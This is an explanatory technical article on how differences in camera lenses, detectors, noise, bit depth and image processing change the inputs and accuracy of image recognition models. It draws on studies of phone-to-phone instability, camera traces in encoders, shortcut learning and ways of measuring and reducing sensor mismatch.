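# How differences in camera and detector hardware affect recognition models

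## How a camera turns a scene into the image a model sees

A recognition model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that finds or names objects in images. Engineers train it on thousands of images with labels such as "car" or "tumour", adjusting the network until its outputs agree with the labels. These images come from particular cameras, but the camera may later change because a manufacturer discontinues a part, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a drone operator fits a sharper or cheaper sensor. The model then receives different numbers for the same objects, and its accuracy may fall, rise or stay the same.

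How a hardware difference affects a recognition model depends a good deal on where in the camera the difference lies. Visible-light and thermal cameras produce images in the same basic stages. A lens forms an image on the detector, an array of pixels that turns light or heat into an electrical signal. A converter turns the signal into numbers, and a processor turns the numbers into a finished picture. Two cameras of the same modality (both visible-light, say, or both thermal) can differ at every stage.

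### Lens and detector

Every lens spreads a point of light into a small blot, called the point spread function, because of diffraction and aberrations (imperfections in how the lens bends light). The blot differs between lenses and across a single frame. Mosleh, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution*, measured this blur for phone cameras from Google, Samsung and Xiaomi, and fitted it separately for each patch of the field of view and each colour channel. Their model also includes vignetting, the darkening of an image towards its corners.

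Blur does the most damage to objects that appear small in the image, such as a distant vehicle or drone, which may be only about 4 pixels wide. Richards (2021), in *FLIR Systems Infrared Imaging Radiometry Handbook*, pointed an uncooled thermal camera at a 65 °C heat source through smaller and smaller openings. The camera measured 65.7 °C at the centre of an opening about 38 pixels wide, 62.7 °C at 7.5 pixels, and 49.1 °C at roughly 4 pixels. The reading fell because blur mixed the cooler surroundings into the spot.

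Smaller pixels sample the image more finely, but each one catches less light and usually holds less charge. Richards simulated two infrared cameras viewing a set of hot bars through 15 km of air. The camera with larger pixels produced a blockier picture with slightly higher contrast.

Detectors also differ in spectral response, meaning how strongly they react to each wavelength. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *RAWild* that the relative strength of a colour camera's red, green and blue channels can vary by a factor of three or more across sensors and light sources. Richards used a thermal camera to image a propane torch flame through two filters, both within the ordinary 3–5 micron infrared band. Between 4.2 and 4.4 microns, the flame is opaque because hot carbon dioxide glows strongly there. Between 3.8 and 4.0 microns, the gas emits almost nothing, so the camera can measure the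 metal inside the torch nozzle. Pixels in a thermal detector may also respond unequally to the same heat, which adds a fixed pattern to the image.

### Noise and dynamic range

EMVA Standard 1288 (European Machine Vision Association, 2021), a standard for measuring cameras, describes the next steps. Photons strike a pixel during the exposure, and a fraction of them (the quantum efficiency) release electrons. A capacitor converts the collected charge to a voltage, an amplifier boosts it, and a converter rounds it to a whole number.

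Two sources of noise matter most. Electrons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects S electrons on average fluctuates by about √S from one exposure to the next. This is shot noise, and no engineering can remove it. The electronics add read noise, r, which does not depend on the signal. Because the two are independent, their squares add, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = S / √(S + r²)

EMVA's full formula also has a term for the rounding, which is usually small enough to leave out. An old sensor that collects 100 electrons from a dim object, with a read noise of 10 electrons, would have an SNR of 100/√200, or about 7. A new sensor that collects 200 electrons from the same object, with a read noise of 2, would reach 200/√204, or about 14. Doubling the signal alone would have raised the SNR to 11.5, and cutting the read noise alone would have raised it to 9.8.

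Low read noise on a specification sheet is less of an advantage for bright scenes than for night scenes, because shot noise dominates in strong light. For a cooled infrared camera whose pixels hold about 4 million electrons in normal use, Richards gives 2,000 electrons of shot noise, 642 of read noise and 800 from the other electronics. The total noise, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 2,250 electrons. Removing the read noise would improve the SNR by only 4%.

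Dynamic range is the ratio between the strongest and weakest signals a detector can record in one image. A common approximation divides the full well, the most electrons a pixel can hold, by the read noise, and expresses the result in decibels:

Dynamic range = 20 log₁₀(full well / read noise)

If the old sensor has a full well of 10,000 electrons and read noise of 10 electrons, its dynamic range is 20 log₁₀(10,000/10), or 60 dB. A new sensor with a full well of 20,000 electrons and read noise of 2 electrons has a dynamic range of 20 log₁₀(20,000/2), or 80 dB. EMVA uses a stricter minimum, the signal at which the SNR equals 1. That is about 10.5 electrons for the old sensor and 2.6 for the new one, which lowers their dynamic ranges to 59.6 and 77.9 dB. EMVA also warns that the usable maximum is normally below the full well, because the converter reaches its highest number before the pixel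 is full.

A better detector needs a converter with enough bit depth, the number of binary digits used per pixel. A 12-bit converter has 4,096 levels, so over a range of 20,000 electrons each level spans about 5 electrons. That is more than the new sensor's read noise, so rounding would lose part of the detector's improvement. A 14-bit converter, with 16,384 levels, would preserve it.

The new sensor is better by every measure so far, but it still changes the model's input. At the same gain, its pixel values are twice as large, and its noise has a different grain. It collects twice the electrons in a well twice as deep, so both sensors saturate at the same scene brightness and all of the extra 20 dB of dynamic range lies in the shadows. Where the old images had grainy near-black, the new ones have structure that was absent from the model's training images. Liu and colleagues showed how sensitive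 a model can be to such changes by training object-detection models on unprocessed images from three datasets, then shifting the colour temperature, exposure and bit depth one at a time. Accuracy dropped sharply once any of them left the training setting.

### From raw image to finished image

The converter's output is the raw image. In most cameras an image signal processor (ISP), which may be a chip or software, turns it into the finished picture. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) models the ISP as seven steps in order: subtracting the black level, demosaicing (filling in the two colours that each pixel did not record), white balance, colour correction, sharpening, noise removal and gamma correction, which brightens the dark tones. Manufacturers choose and tune these steps differently, so two cameras with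 the same detector can produce different pictures. *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era* (2026) describes a design in which a single neural network, tailored to each camera, replaces most of these steps.

A faithful simulation of a new camera adds noise to the raw image and then runs the processing, because real noise enters before the ISP. Demosaicing then spreads that noise across neighbouring pixels, and gamma correction amplifies it in dark areas. A common shortcut is to test a model on finished images with random noise added, but Oala and colleagues object that this may produce images no camera could.

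Tone mapping can change an image a great deal. It compresses a signal, often 14 or 16 bits deep, into the 256 levels of an 8-bit image. Thermal cameras rely heavily on automatic gain control (AGC), which readjusts this compression from frame to frame according to what is in view.

Richards illustrates the difficulty with a thermal image of a boy in a kitchen with a mug of hot water. Most pixels lie between 4,400 and 12,000 on a 14-bit scale, and the mug is at the maximum, 16,383. Spreading 256 grey levels evenly over the whole scale leaves the boy and the kitchen with little contrast. Spreading them from 4,400 to 11,500 gives the kitchen more contrast but turns everything hotter pure white. If a camera automatically sets its limits to the coldest and hottest pixels, an object at 8,000 comes out at grey level 129 without the mug in the frame and 77 with it, though the object's temperature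 has not changed.

Other methods use a nonlinear mapping. Plateau equalization gives more grey levels to the temperature ranges that contain more pixels, up to a cap. An adaptive version does this separately for each section of the image, which produces strong contrast everywhere but, as Richards notes, can also make noise more visible. Two thermal cameras with identical detectors can therefore give a model quite different images of the same street. According to Richards, the raw 14-bit data suits most automatic video-analysis systems better than the 8-bit version made for human viewing.

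### Scoring a recognition model

An object-detection model draws boxes around objects and gives each box a score. The operating threshold is the score above which a box counts as a detection. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also loses some real objects.

The miss rate is the share of real objects that the model fails to find at a given threshold. It means little without the number of false alarms, because a model that reports objects everywhere has a miss rate of zero.

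Average precision (AP) summarises performance over all thresholds. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, from 0 to 1 or, in many papers, from 0 to 100. mAP is the mean AP over all object classes, and a suffix such as "@50" means that a box must overlap the labelled box by at least 50% to count. Because AP covers every threshold, it can stay the same when a new camera shifts all the scores, even if that shift changes the alarm rate at the one threshold in use.

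### Information loss and mismatch

Each camera has its own P(x|z), the probability of each possible image x given the scene z. Changing the camera changes P(x|z) but not the scenes or their labels. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) defines "acquisition shift" this way.

In practice, other things tend to change along with the camera. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe a hypothetical model that is trained on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly older patients, then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners and patients of other ages. If its accuracy falls, either the scanner or the population could be the cause. Castro et al. also distinguish labels that exist independently of the image, such as a laboratory result, from labels that people draw on the image. Drawn labels can change with the camera,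 because annotators may trace a blurred edge differently from a sharp one. In a careful comparison, researchers label each scene once and use that label for both cameras.

A new camera can make a recognition model less accurate through information loss or mismatch. With information loss, the new image contains less of what the model needs to recognise the object, for example because blur has merged two shapes or the highlights have saturated. Retraining cannot recover this information. With mismatch, the image contains the needed information but looks different from the training images, and retraining can restore the model's accuracy. One sensor can cause both problems, and even a better sensor can cause mismatch.

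Three measurements separate mismatch from the new sensor's own effect: the old model on the old sensor, the old model on the new sensor, and a retrained model on the new sensor. Mismatch is the retrained model's score on the new sensor minus the old model's score on the new sensor. The new sensor's own gain or loss is the retrained model's score on the new sensor minus the old model's score on the old one. Two invented cases, with AP from 0 to 100, show why the retrained model is necessary.

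| | Old model, old sensor | Old model, new sensor | Retrained model, new sensor | Mismatch | Sensor's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensor | 70 | 55 | 78 | 23 | +8 |
| Poorer sensor | 70 | 55 | 58 | 3 | −12 |

An engineer who ran only the old model would see the same 15-point drop in both cases, and couldn't tell from it whether to retrain the model or return the sensor.

Subtracting a model's score on unfamiliar images from its score on familiar ones measures the effect of the shift only if both sets are equally difficult. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, gives the example of a model trained to find wheat heads in European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the task is harder there, and even a model trained on those fields would score lower. Comparing differently trained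 models on the same test images avoids this problem. On the wheat data, a model trained only on the original regions scored 49.6% on the new ones, while a model whose training included some images from the new regions scored 63.3%. The 13.7-point gap is therefore due to the shift, not to harder fields.

When the sensor changes, the mismatch figure meets this condition automatically because both of its scores come from the new sensor's images. The sensor's gain or loss compares scores from different images, so measuring it requires paired recording, in which both devices capture the same objects, or, failing that, two test sets of equal difficulty.

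The amount of training data must match as well. A model retrained on 1,000 new images will probably do worse than one trained on 100,000 old ones, and the difference would be mistaken for information loss. None of the datasets in *WILDS* had enough images from the new conditions for a full-sized training set. Where possible, *WILDS* swapped some new images into the old training set and kept the total about the same. This may understate what a specialised model could do, since one model must now fit both kinds of image. The opposite error is to keep all the old images, add many new ones, and attribute to the sensor an improvement that came from the extra data.

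Even when everything else is equal, a low score after retraining does not prove that information is missing. *Information-driven design of imaging systems* (2024) argues that judging hardware by its decoded results mixes the quality of the hardware with the quality of the algorithm. Liu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the same object-detection model on 24-bit images from a Sony detector, once in raw form and once after a standard ISP. The model reached an mAP@50 of 0.418 on the processed images and 0.304 on the raw ones, even though processing cannot add information about the scene. An engineer who finds an apparent loss after retraining should try another tone mapping before blaming the detector.

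## The same objects photographed with different phones and cameras

App developers often run one recognition model on many kinds of phone, each with its own lens, detector and image signal processor (ISP). In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) measured how much the choice of phone changes such a model's answers.

### Five phones facing one screen

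Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, and one model each from LG, HTC and Motorola) in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed 1,537 images of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, which the phones photographed from five angles, producing 68,125 photos. The researchers ran all the photos through the same version of MobileNetV2, a small classification model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. A classification model names the main object in an image and is usually scored by accuracy, the share of images it names correctly.

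Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%. Yet for 14 to 17% of the images, the model was right about at least one phone's photo and wrong about another's. Cidon and colleagues call this share instability. They leave out images that the model got wrong on every phone, because it is hard to say whether one wrong answer is worse than another.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many of a model's answers will change when one camera replaces another, because gains on some images cancel losses on others. Suppose two phones photograph the same 100 objects and the model names 60 correctly from each phone. Instability, the share of objects named correctly from only one of the phones, is zero if these are the same 60 objects. But if the model names 52 objects correctly from both phones, 8 from the first phone only and 8 from the second only, instability is 16%, even though accuracy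 is still 60% on each phone. With two cameras, the accuracy gap is the difference between the two "only" groups, while instability is their sum.

The 14 to 17% may overstate the effect of swapping one camera for another. An image counts as unstable if even one of the five phones disagrees, so adding phones can only raise the figure, and a swap involves just two devices. Some instability also has nothing to do with the device. The researchers took two photos of a water bottle with the same Samsung phone, about a second apart and without touching it, and the model labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Still, instability was much lower among photos from a single phone than across phones.

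Most unstable images were borderline cases. The model gave its right and wrong answers on these images similar scores, usually low, so a small change in the pixels could change the result. In the exceptions, the model gave a high score to one phone's photo and a low score to another's.

### Where the disagreement came from

To see how much the ISP mattered, Cidon and colleagues converted raw files from the iPhone and the Samsung twice, once with ImageMagick and once with Adobe Photoshop, so that both versions of each photo shared the same lens, detector and moment of exposure. The model classified 54.75% of the ImageMagick versions and 49.96% of the Photoshop versions correctly, and instability was 14.11%. By the arithmetic above, the model was right only on the ImageMagick version for about 9.5% of files and only on the Photoshop version for about 4.7%. Software alone can therefore cause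 about as much disagreement as five different phones, although two desktop programs may differ more or less than two phones' built-in processing. Saving the same raw photos in different compressed formats caused less instability, at 9.66%.

The processor that runs the model made no measurable difference. Another five phones, given identical image files, showed instability of only 0.64%, because two of them decoded JPEG files slightly differently from the other three. With lossless PNG files, all five phones produced the same results.

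### Training the model to ignore the phone

Cidon and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, meaning that they continued its training on a smaller set of new images. They gave each Samsung photo x a partner image x′ and adjusted the model to minimise

L = L₀(x) + α Lₛ(x, x′)

L₀ is the usual penalty for a wrong label. Lₛ penalises the model for responding differently to the two images, and α sets the weight of this penalty. In one version, Lₛ is the distance between the lists of numbers the model computes for the two images just before its final answer.

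When the partner image was the iPhone's photo of the same picture, instability between the two phones fell to 3.91%. The paper describes its best result as a reduction of about 75%, which implies that instability started near 16%. The extra penalty accounts for only part of this reduction, because ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos, with no partner images, lowered instability to 7.22%.

A developer may not need many photos from the new phone. Instability was 4.22% with only ten iPhone photos per class as partners. It was 4.52%, under another version of Lₛ, with no iPhone photos, only copies of the Samsung photos with random changes to colour, contrast, brightness and compression. Accuracy also rose slightly, so the model had not become consistent merely by making the same mistakes on both phones. Much of the original disagreement was therefore mismatch, which further training could remove.

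Two other remedies helped less or had larger drawbacks. Converting both phones' raw files with the same program cut instability by an average of 11.5% of its original value, but only two of the five phones could supply raw files. Counting a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the model's top three improved both accuracy and instability by about 30%, but this doesn't help a system that must act on one answer.

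### Later comparisons between cameras

A phone pointed at a screen also photographs the screen itself, which may affect these figures. To test how much such a set-up matters, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 ImageNet pictures and rephotographed them with one camera in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*. With automatic exposure, average accuracy across 12 model configurations was 53.9% when the pictures were small on the page and 86.3% when they were larger.

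The ranking of methods also changed. In an existing set of rephotographed prints, a system that chose the exposure to suit the recognition model had beaten automatic exposure by about 20 points on the same 20 pictures, but it did slightly worse than automatic exposure in all four of Yuan and colleagues' own set-ups. The comparison between the five phones was fair because they all faced the same screen, but one should not expect a rate of 14 to 17% outdoors.

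In *Effect of Camera Choice on Image-Classification Inference*, Brown, Nguyen and Raj (2024) photographed five real cups and mugs with six webcams, at five distances and against three backgrounds, and gave the 4,650 images to one fixed model, ResNet-18. For three webcams with similar fields of view, they counted how often the model gave the same top answer for matching images from two cameras. The answers agreed 81 to 86% of the time against a plain background, depending on the pair of cameras, but only 37 to 51% of the time against the busiest background.

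The researchers deliberately chose objects that were hard to tell apart. Against the busy background, the model labelled one object "cup" in 58% of the images from one webcam and never "mug". With another webcam, it labelled the same object "mug" in 40% of images and "cup" in 2%. The researchers did not decide which label was right, so their figures measure disagreement rather than error. They also took only one image for each combination of camera and conditions, so some of the disagreement could be the shot-to-shot variation that Cidon and colleagues saw with a single phone.

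Both of these experiments used models trained on photos from many cameras, but a model trained on photos from only one can depend far more on that camera. Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024), in *HeteroSwitch*, photographed a monitor with nine phones, trained a model on each phone's photos, and tested it on photos from the other eight. Accuracy was always highest on the phone that supplied the training photos. On the other phones, it fell by between 1.0% and 50.7%, averaging 19.4%.

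The size of the drop depended on the pair of phones and on which of the two supplied the training photos. A model trained on LG G7 photos lost 32.7% on a Google Pixel 5, while one trained on Pixel 5 photos lost 20.0% on the G7. A model moved from a Pixel 2 to a Pixel 5, which have similar hardware and software, lost only 1.0%. A test result for a switch from sensor A to sensor B may therefore not hold for a switch from B to A.

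Raw images made the problem worse. Averaged over the training phones, the drop on each target phone was 31.7% to 56.4% with raw images and 13.3% to 33.6% with finished ones. Cidon and colleagues got a small benefit from raw files, but they converted both phones' files with the same program before giving them to the model. Kim and colleagues skipped the processing, so their images kept the full difference between the detectors. A phone's own ISP removes some of that difference, though ISPs also differ from one another, most harmfully in their colour and tone settings.

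Kim and colleagues randomly changed the colour balance and brightness of photos during federated learning, in which phones train a shared model without sending their photos to a central server. The changes raised accuracy on the worst phone from 61.2% to 63.8%, and average accuracy from 64.0% to 66.8%. A fuller version of the method did slightly better. But on photos that real users had taken with more than a thousand types of device, the fuller version raised average precision only from 47.7 to 47.8.

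Larger models cope better with changes in the camera, but are still affected by them. For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed 100 arrangements of real objects with one Canon camera, using the possible combinations of shutter speed, aperture and light sensitivity. Many of these combinations let in the same amount of light and give nearly identical pictures. Of the 23 classification models they tested, every one with accuracy above 80% had at least 200 million parameters and had been trained on at least 400 million images. Even so, models were susceptible to minute changes in the settings, as well as to large exposure errors.

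### Traces of the camera inside the model

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that many models store information about the camera that took an image. A model can be sensitive to a camera's blur or colours without storing such information. They studied 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content should get similar embeddings, so other software can use the embeddings to classify or search images.

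To look for traces of the camera, the researchers collected photos from Flickr along with the camera details saved in each file. A photo's subject could help predict the camera, for instance if bird photographers favoured one brand, so they masked the central 95% of each photo, which was enough to stop the encoders from recognising what it showed. They computed embeddings from what remained and trained a simple classifier to predict the camera from them. The training and test photos came from different photographers, so the classifier could not succeed by learning one person's habits.

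Random guessing among nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained to match images with captions, and more than 30% of the time for some. These rates are too low to identify a camera reliably, but the classifier achieved them using only a small part of each picture.

Ramos and colleagues also took whole, unmasked photos, found the ten photos with the most similar embeddings to each one, and counted how many came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. The share was 70.0% with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, and 54.1% with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. If both types are equally common, an encoder unaffected by camera type would score about 50%. Part of CLIP's excess could come from subject matter, since people may photograph different things with phones than with other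 cameras.

Researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a phone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Each encoder was given one photo and had to find its partner from the other type of camera among photos of other scenes. Every encoder did worse when the photos of other scenes came from the same type of camera as the given photo than when they came from the other type. One encoder fell from a nearly perfect score to below 0.85. For some photos, the encoders matched a different scene taken with the same type of camera more closely than the same scene taken with the other type.

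### When the sensor predicts the answer

It may seem odd for a model to keep information about the camera when its task is to recognise objects. An invented example shows how training can reward this. Suppose an army trains a model to tell tanks from trucks, using 1,000 images of each. Sensor A supplied 90% of the tank images and sensor B supplied 90% of the truck images. A model that reads only the sensor, answering "tank" for A and "truck" for B, gets these results:

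| | Images from sensor A | Images from sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 900 of 900 correct | 0 of 100 correct |
| Trucks | 0 of 100 correct | 900 of 900 correct |

The model is right 1,800 times out of 2,000, or 90%, without having learned anything about vehicles. A test on more images with the same mix of sensors would also give 90%. If every platform then moves to sensor B, the model will label every vehicle a truck, including the tanks. Its accuracy on an equal mix of vehicles will fall to 50%, but a trial with only trucks would not reveal the failure because the model still labels them all correctly.

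Half of this model's training images came from sensor B, so including a sensor in the training set is not enough. The set must contain enough images of each kind of object from that sensor, and the test results need separate figures for each object and sensor. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026), a study of retinal cameras, also recommends reporting results by camera, because overall scores can hide failures.

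A real model would probably use the vehicle's shape as well as the sensor. In the training data, an image from sensor B is nine times as likely to show a truck as a tank. If a vehicle's shape favours "tank" by 5 to 1 and the two clues are independent, the combined odds of a tank are 5 to 9, so the best answer on the training data is "truck". Once every platform carries sensor B, the sensor no longer helps distinguish tanks from trucks. The best answer for this vehicle is then "tank", but the model still outputs "truck". It now misses every tank whose shape favours "tank" by less than 9 to 1. Those tanks are likely to be distant or partly hidden, so a trial with nearby tanks in plain view could miss the problem.

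### Evidence from controlled training sets

This kind of reliance on a convenient but irrelevant clue is called shortcut learning. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) argues that encoders retain traces of the camera through shortcut learning, because camera settings are correlated with subject matter in ordinary training data. Kotseruba and Tsotsos had already found that the settings in 13 common image datasets cluster around a few values. In LAION, a collection of captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that photos of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. Photos of weddings differ from photos of eyewear in aperture, and photos of birds differ from photos of kitchens in exposure time.

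To test whether these correlations cause the sensitivity, the researchers trained models on data in which they controlled the correlation's strength. They began with JPEG compression, which they could change without taking new photos. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, then applied that setting to a chosen share of the class's images and a random setting to the rest. The share ranged from 0%, where compression was unrelated to class, to 100%, where every image had its class's assigned setting.

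As the share rose, the trained models carried more information about compression, and compression interfered more with their recognition of objects. Accuracy on the original test images held up when the link was weak and fell when it was strong, but accuracy rose on test images with the same artificial link as the training set. This is the tank and truck problem again, in which a model that relies on the shortcut scores well because the test set has the same correlation as the training data.

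Although the researchers had manipulated only compression, the models also became more sensitive to image resizing, and the camera's maker and aperture became easier to predict from their embeddings. The models had apparently learned to use fine pixel-level patterns in general. Measurements inside one network, a ResNet50, suggest how. With ordinary training data, information about compression was strong in the early and middle layers and then weakened. With a strong artificial link, it kept growing until the last layers, where the network forms its answer.

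In a second experiment, which used real camera settings, Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION, with a weaker, natural or stronger link between the topic of the caption and the camera's maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. The link, measured by Cramér's V from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 in the three sets. Models trained on the set with the strongest link were the most easily misled by camera type on the 730 photo pairs and the worst at recognising objects. Models trained on the set with the weakest link recognised objects best and tended to be misled least.

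The link had no clear effect on how well a classifier could predict camera settings from the embeddings, which slightly weakens the account. But the results were consistent on whether the camera interferes with recognition, which is what matters to anyone changing a sensor.

The same sensitivity can be useful for other tasks. Models trained with strong compression links were noticeably better at telling AI-generated images from real photographs, which depends on fine pixel patterns. A team that checks images for forgery may therefore want to keep this sensitivity, even though a team that recognises vehicles would rather remove it.

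### Weakening the shortcut

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies on models trained with ordinary data. The simpler one was to randomly recolour the training images, blur them or turn them grey, so that fine camera traces became a less reliable clue.

The other remedy works on a model that is already trained. It adds one layer that transforms the embeddings, along with a classifier that predicts the compression setting from the transformed embeddings. Training adjusts the layer to make the classifier fail while keeping the new embeddings close to the old ones. The researchers made the training data by recompressing existing images, so they needed no photos from another camera.

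The table gives their results for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The last column is the gap, in percentage points, between the results on the two versions of the matching test on the photo pairs. A gap of zero would mean that camera type made no difference.

| Remedy | Recognition accuracy (%) | Camera maker predicted correctly (%) | Gap due to camera type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 23.8 | 3.5 |
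| Altered training images | 77.3 | 21.4 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2 | 19.4 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5 | 18.9 | 1.6 |

Altering the training images more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Adding the layer lowered accuracy by another 0.8 points and did not narrow the gap further. However, the altered training images improved accuracy on less familiar kinds of image, such as sketches, where it rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. The added layer also helped many other encoders on such images, though it sometimes hurt those that were not very sensitive to begin with, such as DINOv2.

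Neither remedy requires knowing which camera took which image, but an army that does know can remove the correlation directly. In the tank and truck example, it could count each of the 100 tank images from sensor B, and each of the 100 truck images from sensor A, nine times during training. Every combination would then count as much as 900 images, and the sensor would no longer predict the vehicle. But the model would still learn what tanks look like through sensor B from only 100 images. Recording more tanks with sensor B, ideally alongside sensor A, would solve both the correlation and the shortage of images.

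## Lenses, sensor noise, dynamic range and processing in visible-light cameras

Two phones usually differ in lens, detector and image signal processor (ISP), so comparing them can't show which part changed the model's output. Researchers isolate the cause by changing one part of a camera and keeping the scene the same. Most do this in software because it is hard to buy two cameras that differ only in lens or bit depth.

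### The shape of lens blur

Researchers commonly test a model's robustness to blur by spreading each point of an image into an evenly filled disc that is identical in red, green and blue. Real lenses produce less regular blur. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, tested whether this difference affects model performance.

They began with the wavefront, the surface of a light wave as it leaves the lens. A perfect lens would send out a spherical wavefront that closes in on a single point. A real lens adds small errors, W, which the researchers built up from standard shapes:

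W = λ (A₁Z₁ + A₂Z₂ + A₃Z₃ + …)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. Each Z is a Zernike polynomial, a fixed pattern across the lens opening, and each A is the amount of that pattern. Some patterns put the image out of focus, while others produce astigmatism (a spot stretched in one direction), coma (a spot with a comet-like tail) or trefoil (a three-cornered spot). A calculation based on the Fourier transform converts these errors into the point spread function, h(u, v), which is the share of a point's light that lands u pixels across and v pixels down from its correct position.

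Software then applies h to a sharp image by convolution:

blurred(x, y) = Σ h(u, v) × sharp(x − u, y − v)

The sum runs over all values of u and v. Every pixel spreads its light over its neighbours in the shape of the blot, and overlapping blots add up. The values of h sum to 1, so the picture's overall brightness stays the same. Each colour channel has its own h, which can leave coloured fringes along edges.

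Müller and colleagues matched each realistic blur to a disc-shaped blur that removed about the same amount of detail, so any difference in a model's performance between the two was probably due to the blur's shape rather than its strength. They tested about 70 classification models on ImageNet photos with each kind of blur and compared how the models ranked.

The rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. It averaged 0.28 in the 2023 study. The sequel, *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025), reported an average of 0.21 at the second-strongest of five blur levels, which means that the rankings agreed on about 60% of pairs. Tau for coma was 0.06 when models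 specially trained against image defects were left out, so a model's rank under disc blur was almost no help in predicting its rank under coma.

These strong blurs reduced the average accuracy of a varied selection of models from 76.6% to 42.7% across all five levels. Müller and colleagues regard the strongest levels as an upper limit for blur across a whole picture, though a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall could be affected as badly.

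The 2025 study also included a milder, more realistic test. The researchers used a computer to trace light through 718 published photographic lens designs and chose 100 that covered the whole range of quality. They calculated each lens's blur at five distances from the centre of the frame and applied it to 1,000 photos from COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday scenes. Eight object-detection models averaged an mAP of 47.0 on the original photos and 38.6 on the blurred ones (all AP and mAP scores in this section run from 0 to 100). The average was 40.9 at the centre of the frame and 35.7 near its edge, so a model may recognise an object at the centre but miss it as it moves towards the edge.

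Average mAP ranged from about 20 with the worst lenses to 45 with the best, and its correlation with lens sharpness was above 0.8. Sharpness was measured as MTF50, which lens makers commonly use. It is the finest pattern of stripes that a lens reproduces with half of its original contrast. MTF50 is therefore a fair guide to how much a lens will reduce a typical model's accuracy, although disc blur is a poor guide to which model will be most robust.

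A real lens change could turn out better or worse than these figures, because the COCO photos had already passed through one lens and the simulation added no noise or image signal processing. The simulation also gave each lens a detector with suitably sized pixels, so it did not cover the common upgrade of putting a detector with finer pixels behind the old lens.

Much of the harm from blur came from a mismatch between training and test images. Müller and colleagues trained a ResNeXt50 classifier on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without realistic blur in the training images. At the middle blur level, training with blur raised accuracy from 24.9% to 54.4%, and it lowered accuracy on sharp images by less than two percentage points. At the strongest level, accuracy rose only from 13.7% to 28.5%, far below the 75.6% that the same model reached on sharp images. Some of the remaining gap was probably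 due to information that the blur had removed. The models tested usually gained least on disc blur, the one shape missing from the training images, so it helps to train on the blur of the lens that will be used in deployment.

### Pixel size, bit depth and exposure

In *Neural Network Generalization*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of the detector, as Müller and colleagues later did for the lens. Liu's team generated about 4,000 city scenes, traced the light through a lens onto a simulated automotive detector, and trained Mask R-CNN, an object-detection model, to find cars. Average precision (AP) differed by no more than about one point between repeated training runs.

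The model is old, but the study's design is still unusually helpful. The study trained and tested on every combination of several camera versions, which gives the three measurements needed to separate the effect of mismatch from the gain or loss in performance due to the sensor itself. The table arranges some of the results this way, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Change | Old model, old sensor | Old model, new sensor | Retrained model, new sensor | Mismatch | Sensor's gain or loss |
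|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monochrome, 8 to 10 bits | 78.6 | 62.3 | 78.6 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Monochrome, 10 to 8 bits | 78.6 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Colour raw, 10 to 16 bits | 79.0 | 71.8 | 79.2 | 7.4 | +0.2 |
| Colour raw, 10 to 8 bits | 79.0 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 16.2 | −41.5 |
| Exposure set by centre of scene, then by whole scene | 79.3 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 0.5 | −8.1 |

The monochrome detector is a clear case of mismatch between training and test data. A model trained on ten-bit data did no better than one trained on eight-bit data, but a model trained on eight-bit data lost 16 points when it was given ten-bit data. Upgrading the converter without retraining the model would therefore have made this system considerably worse.

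Changing the exposure rule had the opposite result. When the camera set its exposure by the brightest part of the whole scene, a bright sky could force a short exposure that left the cars too dark. Retraining recovered only half a point of the nearly nine lost, because the sensor had not collected enough light from the cars.

The 41.5-point loss with 8-bit colour images occurred because the retrained model failed to learn from the raw version, not because information was lost. When the researchers demosaicked the 8-bit images, which adds no information about the scene, AP rose to 80.0. At 10 and 16 bits, demosaicking made little difference. One likely reason is that a car in shadow beneath a bright sky occupies only the lowest few levels of an 8-bit image, while a 10-bit converter divides the same range of brightness four times as finely.

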